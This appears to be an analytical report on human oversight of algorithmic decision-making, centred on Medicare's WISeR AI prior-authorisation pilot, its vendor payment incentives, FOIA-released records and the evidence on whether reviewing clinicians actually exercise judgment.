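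Green wants agencies to provide evidence that human oversight works instead of assuming it does. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to publish a written case for it that includes this evidence. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Without evidence, Green argues, people should assume that the oversight is likely to fail. For example, an agency that wanted AI to help decide which treatments Medicare covers could not just promise that a clinician would review the results.

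The tests would begin with members of the public in a laboratory, where researchers can try different designs quickly and at low risk. Professionals would then try the system, also in a laboratory, before the agency used it on real cases. If the agency went ahead, it would keep monitoring how staff used the system, for instance by checking whether they overrode it more often for one racial group than another.

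Green would rule out some systems before their human oversight is tested, by banning certain uses outright, such as police facial recognition, and by leaving decisions to people when a task needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. When a task needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would automate most of the task, because too much human involvement could make the results worse.

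### Whether better design answers the objection

Defenders of human oversight reply that much of the evidence against it comes from cases where it was badly designed. The Allegheny workers had independent information, relevant experience and permission to disagree, and they resisted many wrong scores. Green acknowledges this result but gives more weight to the many studies in which people failed. Both readings are reasonable. Useful oversight is possible, as the Allegheny case shows, but the larger body of research shows that an agency shouldn't expect it by default.

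Green also accepts that design can help. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion has improved results in some experiments. With the brain-scan tool, the radiologist would look at the scan and record an opinion first. The hospital would lose some of the time the tool was meant to save, and for a suspected stroke the delay might do more harm than the extra check prevents. The hospital could compromise by hiding the output on a random sample of less urgent scans and comparing the results.

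Better design does not answer the objection about legitimacy. Even perfect reviewers could make an unjust system harder to oppose, because its defenders could point to how few mistakes it makes. This is a reason to decide whether to use the system at all before deciding who will supervise it, as Green proposes. The risk does not justify weaker oversight, because more accurate software would have the same effect.

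The two sides largely agree on the need for tests. The Parliament Magazine article accepts that oversight can work and says the EU's AI Act should require evidence that it does. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, find that the list of abilities in Article 14 of the Act is too vague to determine whether oversight is effective in a particular case, so courts may have to decide.

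Cost is the strongest practical argument against a strict burden of proof. Langer and colleagues warn that small organisations may lack the staff to show that they comply, and a full experiment in every clinic or shop would be excessive. A provider could instead test its oversight design once with realistic users and publish the results, and each deployer could run a smaller check on its own staff by deliberately inserting errors for them to catch. The deployer's check would be too small to measure a reviewer's performance precisely, but it could reveal that reviewers were not checking the system's outputs at all.

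## Human review in Medicare's AI prior-authorisation pilot

Since January 2026, technology companies have used AI to help decide which treatments Medicare will pay for in six US states. The government's main safeguard is a rule that a qualified clinician must review every refusal. The rule is public, but much of the evidence about how the companies work was released only because a campaign group sued.

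Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have a disability. Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before a treatment. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, is testing wider use of prior authorisation through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and should run until the end of 2031.

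Doctors in these states need advance approval for 13 services to be confident that Medicare will pay. These include steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators, skin substitutes for chronic wounds, neck fusion and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. CMS considers these services prone to fraud or overuse, with some reason. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700 per cent in two years, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*.

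CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) reports that prior authorisation helped cut Medicare's half-yearly spending on five other outpatient services from $51 million in 2019 to $35 million in 2023. The fall in spending does not show how many of the patients who went without treatment needed it.

### From request to decision

CMS assigned one vendor to each state. In Oklahoma, for example, the vendor is Humata Health. A clinic there requesting approval for a spinal injection uploads the patient's notes and scans to Humata's portal, or sends them to Medicare's regular claims contractor, which forwards them. Humata's software compares the records with Medicare's coverage criteria and can approve the request without involving a clinician.

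Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, told KFF Health News that requests get an "immediate yes" in 88 per cent of cases where the clinical data supports approval. The figure excludes requests that the data does not support, so it is not the overall approval rate.

If the software does not approve the request, Humata can refuse it only after a clinician confirms that it does not meet Medicare's criteria. CMS expects a decision within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient, according to its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). The refusal letter must explain the decision in detail. The clinic can resubmit the request as often as it likes, and can ask to discuss it with a vendor clinician who has relevant expertise.

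The clinic cannot appeal against the refusal. DLA Piper (2026) explains that it must first give the injection and submit a claim, which Medicare then denies. The clinic or the patient can appeal against that denial. Because someone has to risk paying for the treatment before an appeal is possible, a low number of appeals would be poor evidence that the refusals were right. The clinic can also skip prior authorisation, but a vendor clinician then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

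The public knows little about what the software shows these clinicians. Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, told doctors it had tuned its AI to find specific information in patients' charts, according to the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Model* (2026). Such a tool could save reviewers time, but those who read only the extracts will miss whatever the tool missed. CMS's guide does not require clinicians to form their own view before they see the software's results.

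### A fee for each lasting refusal

A vendor earns nothing for approving a request. If it refuses one and the refusal stands, CMS pays it 25 per cent of what Medicare would probably have spent. CMS estimates that amount by taking the average payment for the service in the region and reducing it by the proportion of claims that Medicare's contractors were already denying. It then lowers the fee if the vendor scores badly on quality.

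If the average payment is $1,000 and contractors were already denying 3 per cent of claims, the vendor's share is 25 per cent of $970.

| Vendor's quality score | Share of the fee it keeps | Fee for one refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100 | 100% | $242.50 |
| 60–84 | 95% | $230.38 |
| Below 60 | 90% | $218.25 |

With 100 lasting refusals and a high score, the vendor would earn $24,250. If its score then fell to the bottom band, it would need only 12 more refusals to earn more than before. The quality adjustment is therefore too small to deter wrong refusals on its own.

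Other rules do more to discourage wrong refusals. The vendor loses its whole fee if the clinic resubmits within 120 days and wins approval, or if an appeal succeeds. It also pays for its clinicians' time, including time spent on resubmissions. CMS can withhold payments or remove a vendor from the pilot. But the lost fee and the cost of reviewing resubmissions depend on the clinic's persistence, so the vendor still earns money from a wrong refusal if the doctor or patient gives up.

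According to the Congressional Record (2026), Medicare's regular contractors have no such stake because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews. CMS has paid auditors contingency fees before, and DLA Piper says those fees led to denials and a large backlog of appeals. WISeR's payment arrangement makes the independence of the vendors' clinicians more important, especially since the vendors employ them, but it does not prove that vendors refuse requests they should approve.

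### What the public could learn at launch

CMS disclosed a good deal about the pilot's design in its official documents. Its call for applications, published six months before the launch, listed the services and stated that a clinician must review refusals but not approvals. It also stated that vendors would receive a percentage of the savings and have to report figures on approvals, refusals and resubmissions, and that CMS would audit their decisions. A CMS fact sheet stated that the vendors would employ the reviewing clinicians. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* stated that a licensed clinician, "not a machine", would recommend any refusal.

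A careful reader could therefore have spotted the conflict of interest before the first request arrived. But the call for applications did not give the vendors' percentage or the size of the penalty for poor quality. A complaint filed in March later put the vendors' share at up to 20 per cent, while the guide dated May gives 25 per cent. CMS had revised the payment method in December 2025, which may explain the difference.

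None of these documents could show how the vendors would behave, since the pilot had not begun. They also included no test results for the software. Doctors had no model card, and the department that oversees CMS is now ending a similar documentation requirement for hospital software.

### What the lawsuit revealed

On 29 January 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, asked CMS for the vendors' contracts, tests of their software, user manuals, audits and monitoring data. It made the request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records. CMS missed the deadline for a reply, and EFF sued on 25 March (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act*, 2026).

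EFF published about 1,000 pages of records on 8 September, more than seven months after requesting them. Cohen (2026) reports in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that two vendors alone refused more than 20,000 prior-authorisation requests in the pilot's first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington state, refused more than it approved. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days.

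The pilot's 20,000 refusals affected many people, but they do not show that the vendors were wrong. A clinic that resubmits a request may receive several refusals for one patient, and some requests probably lacked documents. Virtix's record is more worrying. It refused most requests, so it either received unusually poor ones or applied the criteria more strictly than other vendors.

A high approval rate can be misleading. The records show that about a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. Since CMS would not delay the start, Innovaccer said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. This protected patients from faulty refusals, but nobody would be checking for the waste the pilot was meant to prevent. Innovaccer was still building and training its team of reviewers after the launch, according to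 the Ohio State Medical Association.

In its June 2025 call for applications, CMS said it wanted to exclude services where a delay could harm the patient. But an internal plan from the same month listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among possible additions in later years. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS innovation centre that runs the pilot, told KFF Health News in June 2026 that CMS was not currently considering changes to the list of services.

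*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) introduces over 800 more pages of records that EFF published on 27 October, including letters from CMS to four of the six vendors. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) gives the details.

| Vendor | Date of letter | CMS's complaint | Vendor's written reply |
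|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | It took "full responsibility" and had resolved most of the causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Its portal had missed an extended deadline | None in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | The problems were technical and did not affect clinical review |
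| Virtix, Washington | 17 March | Some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of denials raised questions | None in the release |

CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payment. The four letters show that the agency was monitoring the vendors and noticed serious failures within weeks. But three deal mainly with delays and administration, and CMS questioned the decisions themselves only in its letter to Virtix.

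Zyter did not give enough evidence to support its reply. Its clinicians may well have reviewed every refusal properly, but doctors learn the reasons for a refusal from the decision letter. While Zyter was sending no letters, nobody outside the company could check those reasons. A blank letter from Virtix causes the same problem, and the clinic also has to guess what to correct before resubmitting.

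### What a records lawsuit can and cannot reach

These documents are valuable because officials and vendors wrote them to run the pilot rather than to impress the public. Without them, outsiders would have had to rely mostly on official statements and individual complaints. Some information also came from outside the lawsuit. By July, KUOW, a Seattle radio station, had already reported on a CMS letter to Virtix, according to healthcareuncovered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*.

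A lawsuit is a slow and uneven way to assess a system. The pilot was in its ninth month when the first records appeared, and most patients and clinics could not bring a lawsuit. EFF is a critic of the programme, so its summaries stress the failures, although it publishes the records for others to check. The most important limit is that such a request generally covers only records the agency holds. If CMS never collected a vendor's logs of what its clinicians did, the lawsuit may not produce them.

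### Tracing the Texas figures

The most quoted evidence about human review comes from Texas, where Cohere Health handles the requests. In its complaint, EFF says that 62 per cent of requests "have been initially approved" and that 84 per cent are approved "once a human reviews them". It attributes both figures to officials and cites two Washington Post reports from March 2026.

PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* takes the figures from Washington Post Intelligence, the newspaper's specialist service, but describes them differently. It reports that 62 per cent of requests are approved "on the first submission" and that the share rises to 84 per cent after physician review at Cohere. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's summary of the complaint, gives a third version, in which the figures are approval rates on human review for requests the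 AI had denied.

The accounts give the same numbers and the same source for them, but do not make clear when the physician review took place. It could have come before Cohere sent a refusal, as the safeguard requires, or after a clinic had received a refusal and resubmitted the request. The table applies each reading to 1,000 requests.

| Reading | First stage | What happens to the other 380 | Approved in the end |
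|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians check the software before any refusal | Software approves 620 | Clinicians approve 220 and refuse 160 | 840 |
| Clinics resubmit after a refusal | Cohere approves 620 | Clinicians have already confirmed 380 refusals, and Cohere later reverses 220 | 840 |
| 84 per cent applies only to requests the AI denied | Software approves 620 | Clinicians approve 319 and refuse 61 | 939 |

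If the first reading is right, clinicians approved 58 per cent of the requests that the software had not approved. This would be encouraging, because reviewers who merely confirmed the software's results would not disagree with it so often. It would not prove that they were willing to overrule the software, however, because Cohere may have set it to pass every doubtful case to a person without recommending a refusal. In that case, the clinicians were not overriding anything. An override rate also cannot show whether the 160 remaining refusals were correct.

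On the second, less favourable reading, the 62 per cent would already include the work of Cohere's clinicians, who would have confirmed 380 refusals, more than half of which Cohere later reversed. Those clinicians might have approved refusals too readily, or they might have been right on the evidence they had, and the clinics then supplied missing documents. Either way, 220 patients would have had to wait while their clinics tried again.

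The third reading is the least plausible because EFF cites the Texas figures to show that the pilot refuses too many requests. Under this reading, Cohere approved about 94 per cent of requests, more than the 92 per cent that EFF gives for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare.

Other evidence does not settle which of the first two explanations is right. The Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* quotes a Cohere spokesperson as saying that most requests through the company's online system are approved in real time, which fits the idea that software approved the 62 per cent. RISE's *New report*, a summary of the same Washington Post Intelligence research, describes high initial denial rates across the pilot and repeat visits by elderly patients just to strengthen their paperwork, which fits the idea that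 resubmissions caused the rise. The published figures therefore do not establish that clinicians corrected the software.

The comparison with Medicare Advantage is weak too. Its 92 per cent approval rate includes partial as well as full approvals for all kinds of treatment nationwide, whereas CMS chose the 13 services in the pilot because it suspected overuse. CMS would expect a lower approval rate for those services if its suspicion was right.

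### CMS's position

CMS says that clinicians, not software, make every recommendation against payment. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* adds that the pilot does not change Medicare's coverage criteria, and that CMS audits vendors' decisions and cuts or recovers payments when vendors perform badly. CMS also argues that paying only once per patient for each service encourages vendors to decide correctly the first time, since they bear the cost of any resubmissions. It planned to start exempting doctors in July 2026 if vendors approved at least 90 per cent of their requests.

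The pilot keeps Medicare's coverage criteria, but a vendor can apply them more strictly than Medicare's contractors did, or demand more proof that a patient meets them. In May 2026, according to Hanson, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the vendors.

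Some doctors doubt that the clinicians read the files closely. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that he had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the vendor refused the request because of numbness. An Arizona doctor described a refusal that was about the middle of the back when the patient needed an injection in the neck. Both doctors suspected the AI was responsible, but Friese said he had not heard of any such errors by Humata's software.

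These two cases cannot show how common such mistakes are, and a tired reviewer could make them without AI. But if the doctors' accounts are accurate, the clinician's review failed as a safeguard in both cases, whether the AI or a person made the original mistake. The clinician was supposed to compare the reason for refusal with the patient's record, which should have exposed the error each time.

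Delays are better documented. The Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals in April, and Senator Cantwell's office published the results. The hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks for approval alone. The survey does not separate time spent on clinical review from time lost to faulty portals and missing tracking numbers, so it is evidence of delays in the pilot as a whole but does not show how much the clinicians contributed to them.

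### Records that would show whether clinicians exercise judgment

In the oversight template described earlier, the vendor's clinician would provide real-time oversight and CMS's audits systemic oversight. An assessor would need records of both. The last column below relies mainly on the list of released documents on EFF's case page.

| Record | What it would show | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| The software's result and the clinician's decision for each request, with times | Whether clinicians depart from the software, and at what stage | Not among the released records |
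| Cases per clinician and minutes per case | Whether they have time to read the file | Not among the released records |
| Reviewers' screens, manuals and training | Whether they see the software's conclusion first | EFF requested manuals and training materials, but its list does not include them |
| Reviewers' specialties, targets and bonuses | Whether they have the expertise and freedom to disagree | Partly: the vendors' applications and agreements are public, but staffing records are not listed |
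| Refusal letters, with the patient's file | Whether the stated reason matches the evidence | No, for privacy reasons, though CMS's letters describe some faults |
| Results of resubmissions and discussions between doctors | How often a refusal survives a challenge | Not in full: the status reports give some counts of decisions |
| CMS's audits of vendors' decisions | Whether refusals meet Medicare's criteria | The method is public, but audit results are not listed |
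| Results of appeals | Whether Medicare's appeal system upholds the refusals | Not among the released records |

CMS continues to release records, so some of these gaps may close. It could also publish each state's counts of refusals, resubmissions and reversals, which it requires vendors to report, without waiting for the lawsuit or identifying any patient. Those counts should be enough to show whether the Texas figure rose before or after Cohere refused requests.

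The most direct evidence would come from the first record in the table and a sample of patients' files. An independent clinician could read 200 of the files without seeing the vendor's decisions, judge each against Medicare's criteria, and then compare the results with those decisions. If the vendor's clinicians had agreed with the software even where it misread the file, that would show they were not exercising much judgment. The sample should include approvals, because the rules let software approve requests on its own, and an audit of denials alone would miss any wasteful care it approved.
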